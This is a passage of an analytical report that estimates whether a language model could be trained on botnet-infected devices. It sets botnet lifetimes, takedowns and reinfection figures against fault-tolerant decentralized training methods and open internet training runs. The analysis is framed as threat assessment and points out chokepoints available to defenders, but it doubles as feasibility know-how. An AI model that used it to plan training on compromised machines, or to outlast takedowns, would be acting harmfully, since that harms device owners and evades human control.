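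The FBI took control of Raptor Train in September 2024. Black Lotus Labs dates the botnet's start to May 2020, which would mean it had run for more than four years. Schneier on Security's *FBI Shuts Down Chinese Botnet* (2024) reports that the FBI dates it to mid-2021 and counted about 260,000 infected devices as of June 2024. The FBI's count is far higher than the roughly 30,000 devices Black Lotus Labs found active in August, probably because it included devices that had already dropped out. The controllers attacked the FBI's operation but couldn't stop it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

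Most of Raptor Train's malware couldn't survive a restart, so the botnet should have shrunk quickly once its controllers could no longer infect devices. If every host had the same chance of dropping out each day, 30,000 hosts with a mean lifetime of 17 days would fall to about 2,900 in 40 days. Uren doesn't mention Raptor Train returning, but around the start of September 2026 the United States announced that it had disrupted two more Chinese spying systems, QScan and QTRouter, whose operators also used infected devices.

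Aisuru is harder to judge. It appeared in late 2024, as the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports, and had an estimated 300,000 hosts by October 2025. For Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), Martinez looked up Aisuru's command servers in ThreatFox, a public database of addresses reported by security researchers and others. Only 9% of the reported addresses stayed active after the March takedown, but within four months the number of known addresses had grown to more than twice the pre-takedown number.

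This suggests that somebody was rebuilding Aisuru, but it doesn't show how many hosts they had, since a controller can rent new servers without infecting any devices. Censys also warns that ThreatFox contains some false reports and that the number of reports can rise without any increase in servers.

Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru in October 2025 and lasted about five months. Nokia says Kimwolf is no longer active, but more than 20 other botnets are now competing for the same devices. The median attack now involves 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands. Someone who wanted to train a model on these devices would therefore find them split into smaller groups under many controllers.

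Nokia also reports that the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million over the year to June 2026. The takedown came about nine months into that year, so much of the increase may have happened before it. Censys mentions the two together, which makes the rise look like a result of the takedown.

| Botnet | Active before disruption | What the operation did | What happened next |
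|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | 2014 to January 2021, over six years | Took over servers; removed the malware three months later | Returned after ten months, with 130,000 hosts in the next four |
| Mozi | September 2019 to late 2023, about four years | Replaced the malware through an update | Still had about 12,500 hosts a day in 2025 |
| KV | February 2022 or earlier to December 2023, at least 22 months | Removed the malware; blocked command servers | Inactive by the end of January 2024 |
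| JDY | 2022 or earlier to December 2023 | Blocked command servers | Fell from 1,500 hosts to 650; over 1,500 again in June 2026 |
| Raptor Train | May 2020 to September 2024, over four years | Took control of the servers | No reported return |
| Aisuru | Late 2024 to March 2026, about a year and a half | Seized domains and servers | Reported command addresses more than doubled in four months |
| Kimwolf | October 2025 to March 2026, about five months | Seized domains and servers | Inactive; over 20 rivals compete for the devices |

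Even Kimwolf lasted longer than a three-month training run. But the table includes only botnets that became large or dangerous enough to attract the police, which takes time, so it leaves out any that defenders stopped in their first few weeks.

### Rivals and repeat infections

After a takedown, other botnets can take over the infected hosts. In August 2025, American authorities charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, a botnet that customers could rent for attacks, and seized its command servers. Hamid's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that this left about 95,000 infected devices without a controller and that another botnet, Aisuru, took over more than a quarter of them. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* says that devices freed by the takedown were taking part in other botnets' attacks within days.

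Controllers compete for these devices partly because a device can often belong to only one botnet at a time, according to the Journal extracts published in Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet*. A controller can therefore lose hosts to a rival without any police action. This has the same effect on a training run as a cleanup, because the device stops contributing. But the device is still infected, so a study that checks only for infection would miss the change of controller and overestimate how long any one controller could use the device.

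It is less clear how often the same malware returns to the same machine. The best figure for a large botnet comes from Smominru, a mining botnet that infected one in four of its victims more than once, according to Computerworld's *Secrets of latest Smominru botnet variant revealed in new attack*. SecurityWeek adds that some machines were infected again after somebody had removed the malware, probably because the owners hadn't installed security updates.

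This may explain why Harpaz's figures for August 2019 don't match. Smominru infected 90,000 machines that month, but its daily rate implies about 146,000 infections. If a quarter of the machines accounted for all the extra infections, each was infected about three and a half times that month, or roughly once every nine days. This estimate assumes the daily rate held all month. If it is about right, a controller could have kept regaining these machines, but each would have dropped out several times during a 33-day training run.

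Black Lotus Labs gives a similar figure for KV, a "net reinfection rate" of 20.69%. Of the 3,045 devices that the controllers targeted in December 2023, 630 had contact on more than one day with the server that delivered the malware. This is weaker evidence of reinfection than the Smominru figure, because a second contact could mean that the first attempt had failed. Many of the devices may also have been new to the botnet, since KV had averaged only about 100 infected devices a month before then.

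Home devices can be reinfected much faster. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that even if owners restart and clean these devices, something else will generally infect them within minutes of reconnecting. Laboratory tests by Çetin and colleagues mostly support this, but few of the real customers in the same study had devices that caught Mirai again. A botnet's controller therefore can't count on regaining every restarted router within an hour.

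### How many new hosts a botnet needs

For hosts that are almost always on, such as routers and cameras, the replacement formula from the first section simplifies to

new infections per day = N / L

where N is the live population and L the mean lifetime in days. It holds for a botnet of steady size because the hosts spend N × T days infected over any T days, and each infection accounts for L of those days on average.

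Raptor Train's 30,000 hosts stayed in the botnet for 17.44 days on average, so keeping it at that size would take about 1,700 new infections a day. Over 40 days, the length of the internet training run described in *Agora*, that adds up to about 70,000. With the initial 30,000, the total is about 100,000 infections.

Mozi makes it possible to check this relation against a direct count. Each infection creates its own identifier, and Mohammed and colleagues found that the identifiers lasted 48.8 hours on average, or 2.03 days. The average of 12,501 hosts a day isn't quite the live population, though, because it also includes hosts that joined during the day. If A hosts join each day, then A × 2.03 are live at any moment and another A arrive before the day ends, so

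A × (2.03 + 1) = 12,501

which gives about 4,100 new infections a day and a live population of about 8,400. Over about four months, the researchers' crawler found roughly 350,000 hosts in all, or about 3,000 a day. The two results are reasonably close, considering that the lifetimes came from a different instrument, a set of decoy addresses that recorded Mozi's attempts to spread.

The median lifetime was 10.4 hours, and using it in the calculation would have given about 8,700 new infections a day, more than twice as many. But Mohammed and colleagues also found 83 hosts that stayed active throughout the crawl.

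### The same host or another one

The relation counts every infection, whether the device is new or returning. If half of Raptor Train's 1,700 daily infections were devices returning after a restart, the controllers had to find only 850 new devices a day, or about 34,000 over 40 days instead of nearly 70,000.

Published totals suggest that many of Raptor Train's devices were infected again. If the botnet averaged 30,000 live hosts over the 14 months from its peak in June 2023 to August 2024, it needed about 730,000 infections. Black Lotus Labs counted more than 200,000 different devices from the peak onwards. If the true number was close to 200,000, the average device was infected nearly four times. But the true number could be much higher, and the botnet could have averaged fewer than 30,000 live hosts for part of that time.

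JDY, by contrast, regained its size largely by adding other kinds of device. Mozi sometimes grows this way too. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from four to 1,014. Mozi's malware hadn't gained any new methods of attack, so Mohammed and colleagues think the provider's network had probably added a batch of old, vulnerable devices.

New devices can also replace those that a takedown puts out of the operators' reach. Kimwolf spread to Android devices through a maintenance feature that should never be open to the internet. Censys found that the number of devices exposing this feature fell by more than 500 just after the March 2026 takedown, then climbed back to nearly its level a year earlier. Some of these devices may not be vulnerable, because they may require a password.

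A returning host is hardly more useful to the training run than a new one, because both have to download the current weights. Returning hosts mainly help the controller by making the supply of vulnerable devices last longer.

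## How does a training run cope when machines leave?

In synchronous training, every worker stops when one leaves. Companies accept this because data-centre machines rarely fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 16,384 GPUs. The run stopped 47 times for planned work, mostly maintenance, and 419 times unexpectedly, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the recoveries, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

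That is roughly 2,100 days of GPU work for each unexpected stop (16,384 × 54 / 419), so a single GPU would run for almost six years, on average, before causing one. Raptor Train's hosts stayed for about 17 days, so they left more than 120 times as often as a GPU caused a stop.

### How often a machine leaves

If W workers are running and each stays for L days on average, the average time between departures is

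L / W

With 10,000 workers and a mean stay of 17 days, a worker leaves every 2.4 minutes on average. In data centres, larger jobs also fail more often. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) analyses 11 months of records from two of Meta's clusters and finds that, for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between failures. It projects a failure every 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes on 131,072.

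| Mean stay of a worker | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 days (Llama 3's GPUs) | 21 days | 2.1 days | 5 hours |
| 38 days (SystemBC's servers) | 9 hours | 55 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 17 days (Raptor Train's devices) | 4 hours | 24 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 8 hours (an office PC's working day) | 4.8 minutes | 29 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

L has to be the length of an unbroken stay, so a PC that shuts down every evening belongs in the last row. The 38-day and 17-day figures may include gaps, so machines could actually leave more often.

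### Why restarting from checkpoints fails

Saving checkpoints more often means repeating less work after a stop, but each save also takes time. If a save takes s, the run saves once every T, and stops come M apart on average, then the fraction of time lost is about

s/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a stop destroys half an interval's work on average. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this half holds whatever pattern the failures follow. The loss is smallest at

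T = √(2sM)

John Young derived this rule in 1974, and John Daly later refined it to include the time a restart takes. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* that the refinement hardly matters if restarts are much shorter than the time between failures.

The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* meets that condition. Saving took about 18 seconds and unexpected stops came 56.2 hours apart, so the rule gives a checkpoint every 45 minutes. In its main phase, the run saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes and lost about 2.2% of its time, compared with the best possible 1.3%. Reloading after a stop took a median of 31 minutes, which used only about another 1% of the run's time.

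With 10,000 workers, one leaving every 2.4 minutes, and the same 18-second save time, the run would save a checkpoint every 73 seconds. Saving and repeated work would then take up half of the run, even if reloading took no time. With a 31-minute reload, the run would make almost no progress, because about 13 more workers would leave during the reload and each departure would restart it. If departures are random, the chance of getting through 31 minutes without one is about 1 in 300,000, and the run would wait a year and a half on average for such a gap.

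Even with faster reloading, the run would spend little time training. Beam's median recovery took 9.7 minutes. At that speed, a run with these workers would need about two hours to complete one reload, because departures would keep interrupting it. It would then train for 2.4 minutes on average before the next departure, so it would spend less than 2% of its time training. *Agora* also concludes that a run that depends on restarting makes little progress when machines leave every few minutes.

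### Letting the other copies continue

In data-parallel training, losing one copy of the model doesn't have to stop the others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses this property. The paper estimates that a synchronous run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training.

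Their method divides the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out for repairs and the other 11 continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, losing and regaining a group stopped the whole run for about three minutes in total. Each 18-minute cycle then consists of 3 minutes without training, 7 minutes with 11 groups and 8 minutes with all 12, so the useful share is

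(7 × 11/12 + 8) / 18 = 80%

Changing the number of copies during training did little harm to the model. On 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues trained models that use 3 billion weights at a time and repeatedly removed one or three copies of the model for up to 4,000 steps. The quality fluctuated for a while, more so when three copies left together, but ended up about the same as in a run where none left.

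This method still wouldn't be enough for the botnet in the example. The copies of the model exchange corrections after every step, so when a group drops out, the others have to detect the loss, establish which groups remain and repeat the step. Each departure would stop the run for three minutes, but departures are only 2.4 minutes apart. Salpekar and colleagues expect fixes to halve the delay, but even 90 seconds per departure would take up more than half of the run's time.

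### Training apart and averaging rarely

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes exchanges much rarer. It divides the work among learners, each of which is a machine or group of machines with a full copy of the model. All the learners start from the same weights and train alone for H steps on different data. They then average the changes in their weights:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

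Here M is the number of learners, θ_start is the weights they started from, and θ_m is the weights learner m ended with. DiLoCo uses Δ to update θ_start, carrying over part of the previous update as momentum, and the learners begin the next H steps from the result. They send about 1/H as much data as they would if they exchanged corrections after every step.

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues, which avoids sudden peaks in traffic. Like the original DiLoCo, it still needs every learner to take part in each exchange, so one missing learner can stop the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement.

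In this version, a separate program called the syncer collects the fragments. It waits for a minimum number of learners to report, which can be just one, and then a little longer so that others can take part. It averages the fragments it has, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends back the result. The average leaves out any missing learner, and the other learners never wait for it. But the syncer has to keep running. In a botnet it would have the same weakness as a command server, since defenders who cut it off would stop the averaging.

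Douillard and colleagues simulated chip failures to test how training copes with them. They assumed that each chip fails once a year, so that among 1.2 million chips one fails every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips after a failure and add chips back later used 58% of the computing capacity for useful work. With eight learners the figure was 88%, and with 16 it was 93%. They also trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens under these failures. It scored 69.8 on average in text tests, compared with 69.7 for ordinary training.

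Each of the eight learners in the simulation lost a chip about every three and a half minutes. If 10,000 infected hosts with a 17-day mean stay were divided into eight learners, each learner would lose a host only about every 20 minutes. But the botnet would recover more slowly from each loss. The simulated learners reorganised in tens of seconds over data-centre connections, while a new host on a home connection might need hours to download its share of the model.

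Another of their experiments resembles training on PCs that people switch off at night. Four learners trained a 2-billion-weight model throughout, and up to 12 more joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle. With all 12 in the cycle, the run took 62% of the time the four would have needed alone, with no loss of quality. Ordinary data-parallel training with the same extra machines took 80%, because it lost more time whenever they joined.

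Slow connections are still a problem. Douillard and colleagues calculate how fast the links between eight sites must be to keep the chips computing 90% of the time, for a 5-billion-weight model with five-second steps. Ordinary data-parallel training needs 37 gigabits per second. Their method needs 150 megabits per second with compressed messages, still more than a 100-megabit home connection can carry. Slower machines need less bandwidth because each step takes them longer.

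A worker that stays but misses the averaging can do more damage than one that leaves, because it keeps training from old weights. In tests with a 1-billion-weight model, *Agora* found that training got worse when fewer than about 85% of workers took part in the averaging. Training recovered fully once the failing workers were removed.

### Routing around a missing worker

Each DiLoCo learner needs a full copy of the model, which few infected computers could hold. Training an 8-billion-weight model the usual way takes 128 gigabytes of memory, so one learner would need at least six computers, even if each had a 24-gigabyte gaming card. The six would depend on one another, and if computers stayed for a mean of 17 days, one of the six would leave every 2.8 days on average.

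Pipeline parallelism splits a model across such machines by dividing its layers into consecutive stages. In the forward pass, the first stage processes a small batch of text, each stage sends its results to the next, and the last stage measures the errors. In the backward pass, the errors go through the stages in reverse order, and each stage calculates the corrections for its own weights. If one machine leaves an ordinary pipeline, the whole pipeline stops.

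*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) assigns several workers to each stage and chooses a route for each batch during training. Faster workers receive more batches. If a worker doesn't respond, the program sends the batch to another worker in the same stage and avoids the unresponsive one until it announces itself again. Workers can also move from a stage that has plenty of them to one that has lost too many. Training can continue as long as each stage has at least one worker.

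This arrangement suits slow connections better as models grow. In Ryabinin and colleagues' simplified analysis, doubling a layer's width multiplies the computation by about eight, but the data passing between stages by only four. They used SWARM to train a language model with 1 billion distinct weights on rented GPUs that the cloud company could take back at any time, over connections slower than 200 megabits per second.

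SWARM handles departures well in the forward pass but not in the backward pass. If a worker leaves during the backward pass, its intermediate results are lost, and SWARM sends the batch through the whole pipeline again. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that redoes only the missing worker's stage. The system finds the last live worker before that stage and has it resend its stored results to a substitute. The substitute repeats the lost work, and the backward pass continues from the corrections that the later stages have already calculated.

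The comparison of the two methods used 18 simulated machines split across six stages. In each iteration (the processing of one full batch), machines had a 0%, 10% or 20% chance of crashing or rejoining. The table gives the average minutes per small batch for a Llama-like model.

| Chance of leaving per iteration | SWARM, equal machines | Go With The Flow, equal machines | SWARM, unequal machines | Go With The Flow, unequal machines |
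|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.26 | 1.01 | 4.53 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 1.76 | 1.17 | 5.36 | 3.47 |

At a 10% departure rate, Go With The Flow took 1.7 times as long as it did with no departures when the machines were equal, and 2.1 times as long when they were unequal. SWARM took 2.4 and 2.8 times as long, respectively. The results varied a lot between repetitions. For example, one SWARM average of 4.53 minutes had a standard deviation of 4.08 minutes. Blagoev and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model with a 10% crash rate, and it learned about as well per step as it did on a single stable pipeline.

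These departure rates are much higher than botnet lifetimes would produce. With equal machines and a 10% rate, an iteration took about six minutes, so a machine stayed only about an hour on average. A machine with a mean stay of 17 days has about a 0.02% chance of leaving in any six minutes, and one with a mean session of eight hours has a little over a 1% chance. Departures at those rates should slow training much less than the table shows. However, the test used only 18 simulated machines on five real GPUs, and the two machines that supplied the data never left, so it is weak evidence of how thousands of home computers would behave.

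### What a new worker has to fetch

The 21-minute joining time given earlier, for an 8-billion-weight model on a 100-megabit connection, covers only the download of the weights. A new worker also has to start the software, find other workers and catch up with changes made during the download.

The full download is also larger because it includes two running averages needed by the optimizer, the part of the program that turns corrections into changes to the weights. The averages and the more precise copy of the weights total 12 bytes per weight, or 96 gigabytes, and take more than two hours to download. Agora's workers can avoid downloading up-to-date averages by rebuilding them from new training data before their work counts, but that uses computing time.

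| What the worker downloads | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Share of an eight-hour session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 16 GB | 21 minutes | 4% |
| Precise weights and running averages | 96 GB | 2 hours 8 minutes | 27% |
| The same, for one of eight pipeline stages | 12 GB | 16 minutes | 3% |

Splitting the model into stages therefore makes joining much faster, since a worker needs only its own stage. The length of the stay matters just as much, because even the two-hour download takes up only 0.5% of an unbroken 17-day stay.

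While a returning worker downloads the model, the others keep training, so the downloaded copy can be out of date by the time it arrives. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues solve this by having the returning group fetch the weights from the end of the last step while the others train the next one. The returning group then contributes a correction of zero and receives the others' corrections, which bring it to the same state as the others. This works because the fetch usually takes less time than a step, about 20 seconds. Over a home connection, the others would complete many steps during the download.

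Decoupled DiLoCo allows for longer downloads. A learner that was away only briefly resumes with its old weights, and the usual exchange of fragments brings it up to date. A new learner copies the weights and running averages from another learner, stores any updates that arrive in the meantime, and applies them when the copy is complete. But the system limits the download to 24 steps so that the new learner doesn't start from weights that are too old. A download of 2 hours and 8 minutes would fit only if each step lasted more than five minutes.

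### When many machines leave at once

Most of these calculations and experiments assume that machines leave independently. That is reasonable when owners clean or replace their computers one at a time, but a national holiday, a network failure or a takedown can remove thousands at once.

If a run has six stages with three workers each, as in Blagoev and colleagues' test, and each worker independently has a 10% chance of being absent, the chance that at least one stage has no workers is 0.6%. If something gives every worker a 50% chance of leaving at the same moment, that chance rises to 55%. With hundreds of workers per stage, an empty stage is very unlikely in both cases, unless all the workers in one stage are in a region that goes offline.

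Nightfall has a similar effect every day. In the earlier example of infected PCs in three regions, 3,000 of 6,000 live hosts go offline every eight hours and 3,000 others replace them. If hosts instead left at scattered times, after a mean stay of 17 days, it would take more than eight days to lose that many. The model can survive the change because the remaining 3,000 hosts hold copies of it. With fewer workers, each step covers less data, and Salpekar and colleagues found that making smaller changes to the weights helps keep training steady. They multiply each change by the square root of the share of workers remaining, which is 0.71 when half have left.

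Supplying the newcomers would be harder. If each of the 3,000 remaining hosts sent one newcomer the full 96 gigabytes at a home upload speed of 20 megabits per second, the transfer would take nearly 11 hours, so the newcomers' eight-hour day would end before they could start. If the newcomers passed the parts they had already received to each other, the wait would fall to a little over five hours. If the model were split into eight stages, each newcomer would need only 12 gigabytes, which takes 80 minutes to send.

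If a takedown cuts off every host, no live workers can supply the model, so the controller would have to restore it from a checkpoint stored elsewhere. Blagoev and colleagues note that existing systems keep checkpoints on a stable central machine, and that nobody has yet worked out how to store them efficiently on machines that may crash.

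## What have training runs with changing membership shown?

Several groups have trained language models over the internet while participants joined and left. The largest of these models has 72 billion weights and scores about as well as models from 2023 that were trained in data centres. A model can evidently keep learning even if a machine leaves every hour or two. But the participants had powerful GPUs and wanted to take part, and the organisers kept some essential machines or services running throughout.

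### Pluralis-8B

The best-documented run produced Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. *Agora* describes how Pluralis Research, the company Long works for, trained it from 14 May to 23 June 2026 on 500 billion tokens of educational web pages. Only the company's own machines took part until 20 May, when the run opened to anyone with suitable hardware. Eventually, 176 people or organisations contributed 330 machines.

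The model was split into seven stages, each with several workers, as in SWARM. Contributors could run only the five middle stages. The company ran the first stage on eight of its own machines and the last on 16, and kept four in each of the middle stages. About 745 programs called trainers passed the text from stage to stage.

The run settled at about 170,000 tokens per second. It processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its GPUs could in theory perform. The run's dashboard, published by Pluralis Research, lists 6.74 for a similar model on eight H100s in one place, so the run over the internet was about 63% as efficient. Some of the loss was deliberate, because the company put more GPUs in the middle stages than the run needed so that departures wouldn't slow it down. Those GPUs were busy less than about half the time, compared with more than 80% in the first and last stages.

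To test whether the changing membership harmed the model, the researchers trained a reference model on the same data in a stable cluster. The two models' errors fell at almost the same rate, with the reference model's slightly lower. However, the reference run stopped after 27,000 steps while Pluralis-8B continued to 60,000, so the comparison leaves out the largest disruption, near step 40,000. Both runs also used the same compression methods, so the comparison doesn't measure how those methods affected the model.

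The run was small by the standards of AI companies. It took 3.08 × 10^22 operations, a little under 1% of what Beam's first phase needed.

### How long contributors stayed

The company allowed 60 contributors at a time. The run reached that limit within two days of opening and stayed there. It averaged about 61 machines because the admission system sometimes let in one too many. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting repeat visits by the same machine.

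These counts give the mean length of a stay. Over the 34 days when the run was open, 61 machines add up to

61 × 34 = 2,074 machine-days

and dividing by the 607 departures gives 3.4 days. Dividing by the 669 joins instead gives 3.1 days, which is slightly too low because it treats the 62 stays still in progress at the end as finished. A contributor therefore stayed for a little over three days on average, and one left about every 80 minutes. If the calculation used all 40 days of the run, it would overestimate the stay, because contributors weren't there for the first six.

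The average machine joined twice and spent a total of 6.3 days in the run. After the opening rush, there were about 17 joins a day. But on a typical day about 70 different machines took part, only about nine more than were present at once, so many of those joins probably came from machines that had dropped out earlier the same day.

Some departures were automatic. Each worker's software shut itself down if it failed to complete two out of three consecutive rounds of averaging, lost its connection, or ran short of memory.

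### Almost seven hours to join

A new contributor had to catch up before its work counted. It first downloaded a checkpoint of its stage, which the company saved every 500 steps, so the copy was about 250 steps old on average. For the next 400 steps it did no training and received averaged weights from the others. The workers averaged 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so going through all of them took 20 rounds, or 400 steps. For another 100 steps it processed real text to rebuild the optimizer's running averages, but the other workers didn't use its results.

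Each step covered 2,048 pieces of text with 4,096 tokens each, so at 170,000 tokens per second a step took

2,048 × 4,096 / 170,000 = 49 seconds

and 500 steps took nearly seven hours. The download added little. Judging by the amount of data that workers exchanged, a middle stage had about 900 million weights. With the running averages, that comes to about 11 gigabytes, or seven minutes at the minimum speed the company accepted. Contributors could also download the checkpoint while they waited for a place.

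Seven hours is about 8% of a 3.4-day stay, but it is longer than the median Hajime infection lasted. In an eight-and-a-half-hour day, an office PC would have only about an hour and a half left for useful work.

Much of the wait came from a design choice. The company sent contributors to stored checkpoints to avoid overloading its own workers. Its own machines instead copied the current weights directly from another worker, and could start at once if the copy was no more than three steps old. The median contributor could download at 703 megabits per second, fast enough to fetch 11 gigabytes in about two minutes, the time taken by two and a half training steps. A different system could therefore have let many contributors start within minutes, but on a 100-megabit connection the download would still take about 18 steps.

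The catching up seems to have worked, since the researchers found no significant jumps in the model's errors when new workers started contributing.

### When many contributors left at once

Near step 40,000, a large group of contributors left at the same moment. *Agora* doesn't establish why, but suggests an operator's withdrawal, a cloud provider's failure or a network fault as possible causes. The model's errors rose briefly, then fell back within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. A thousand steps took about 14 hours, so the recovery probably took a day or more.

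This result is encouraging for training on unreliable machines, but the test was limited. Only contributors dropped out, so each middle stage still had the company's four workers, and the first and last stages lost nobody. A botnet takedown might leave no workers at all.

The researchers also tested departures on a smaller model with 1 billion weights. They began with 16 workers in each stage and, after about 4,500 steps, removed half the workers from both middle stages. The model kept learning at nearly the same rate as one that had lost no workers. They then added slower machines, some of which processed only a tenth as much text as the fastest, and again saw little effect. Learning slowed only when they added 36 workers with long network delays, which often failed to finish the averaging in time. It sped up again after seven of those workers shut themselves down.

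The 85% threshold in the previous section comes from another test with the same model. The researchers made workers freeze or disconnect during the averaging, at first in one round out of five and later in every round. The model almost stopped improving between steps 9,000 and 12,000, when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed the averaging. In a stage with 16 workers, three failures are enough to fall below that level. After the last faulty workers left around step 14,000, the model's error fell from 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the test.

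Because of this result, the company made workers shut themselves down after repeated failures. The 85% figure is approximate because it comes from one test of a small model with several kinds of failure mixed together. Pluralis-8B was rarely near the threshold. In the middle stage, which the researchers examined most closely, the machines doing the averaging usually received 99% to 100% of the expected data, except for short dips around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000.

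### What held the run together

The company's 44 machines did the most critical work: they ran the first and last stages and did all the averaging. Contributors sent in their weights and received the average, so if one disappeared during a round, the others could finish without it. If an averaging machine disappeared, its share of the weights stayed unaveraged for every worker in the stage until a later round.

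The company's machines probably also supplied more than half of the computing power. The eight in the first stage had a combined peak of 4,030 teraFLOPS (a teraFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second), or about 504 each. If all 44 had the same GPUs, they provided about 22,000 of the run's 39,749 teraFLOPS, or 56%. The company also stored the checkpoints, decided who could join and gave the trainers new text when they ran out, so shutting down its machines would have stopped the run.

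The company screened contributors too. Each needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. A message to the machine and back could take no more than 80 milliseconds, and other workers had to be able to connect to it from outside, which many home routers and company firewalls prevent. The company set the minimum speed based on tests in which averaging failed more often at 50 or 100 megabits per second.

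Most home PCs would fail these checks. Gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090) made up 55% of the contributors' GPUs. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming PC normally has, so many of these machines were probably workstations or rented servers. Another 22% of the GPUs were L40S cards, which are made for data centres.

Above the minimum speed, faster connections made no difference to how much work a contributor did. Delay seemed to matter more. Machines with the shortest delays processed an average of 98 small batches a minute, compared with 58 for those with the longest. But machines with short delays were also more likely to have L40S cards, which did more work than any other card, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

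Volunteers asked to join from 612 different internet addresses, and 208 of these got in, after a median wait of nearly six hours. When a contributor left, another was usually waiting to replace it. About half of the 208 came back at least once.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run open to anyone, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run took roughly 15 times as much computation as Pluralis-8B and about a seventh as much as Beam's first phase. Participants received rewards through a blockchain, a shared public record that many computers maintain.

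Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, data-centre GPUs each with about 14 times the peak speed of an RTX 4090. Each participant could therefore hold the whole model and, like a DiLoCo learner, train alone for 20 minutes before exchanging compressed changes to the weights. Each exchange took 70 seconds on average, even with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time training.

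On average, 24.4 participants were active and 16.9 contributed to each update. A separate program, the validator, tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and chose up to 20 participants per round. It rejected some for poor work or suspected copying. The organisers set the rewards to attract more participants than they needed, so that replacements were ready when people left.

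Participation still fell below the planned level. About halfway through, the researchers had to lengthen the training schedule to reach the intended number of tokens, and they held the size of the weight changes steady for 13,500 steps. Losing participants slowed the run but didn't stop it.

At least 70 different participants contributed. Lidin and colleagues don't give the number of joins and departures, but their figures allow a rough upper limit on how long each took part. With 16.9 contributors, the batch size they used and a little over 21 minutes per round, the run needed about 80 days of training, not counting any pauses. The average participant therefore contributed for at most

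16.9 × 80 / 70 = 19 days

in total, which may include several separate stays.

The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2, but did worse on several tests of common sense. Differences in training data could explain much of these results, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

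No company ran part of the model in Covenant-72B, but the run still depended on the validator and on Cloudflare R2, an online storage service through which participants exchanged their changes. Defenders who knew about a similar hostile run could ask its storage provider to close the accounts.

### Earlier runs and a newer kind

In 2021, volunteers trained sahajBERT, a small language model for Bengali, over the internet. In 2024, INTELLECT-1 did the same for a model with 10 billion weights, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s that could join or leave during training. But people could contribute only by renting H100s that the company running it had chosen, through its platform, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* Its GPUs also spent more time waiting than Covenant-72B's did. Workers trained for about 38 minutes and then took 8.3 minutes to synchronise, so the GPUs were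 training about 82% of the time.

Psyche Consilience used a larger model, with 40 billion weights, and also admitted only approved participants. When Lidin and colleagues tested the version from its first run, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a test with four answers per question, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Taking part at one time | Hardware per participant | Who could join |
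|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 8 H100s | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not reported by Lidin and colleagues | Not reported by Lidin and colleagues | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 24.4 active, 16.9 contributing | At least 8 B200s | Anyone, but a validator chose whose work to use |
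| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 61, plus 44 company machines | One GPU with at least 24 GB | Anyone who passed the hardware checks |

*RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) describes a newer experiment in which scattered machines had an easier job. Fourteen Macs in four countries ran a model with 8.3 billion weights to produce attempted answers to biomedical questions, and a single B200 used those attempts to update the weights through reinforcement learning. The share of questions the model answered correctly rose from 29% to 63%.

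The scattered machines in this arrangement don't have to average anything with each other, so if one leaves, the run mainly loses the attempts that machine was working on. Infected computers could be more useful for this kind of work than for training a model from scratch, but the controller would need an already trained model and at least one good GPU that stayed available.

### How long volunteers' computers stay

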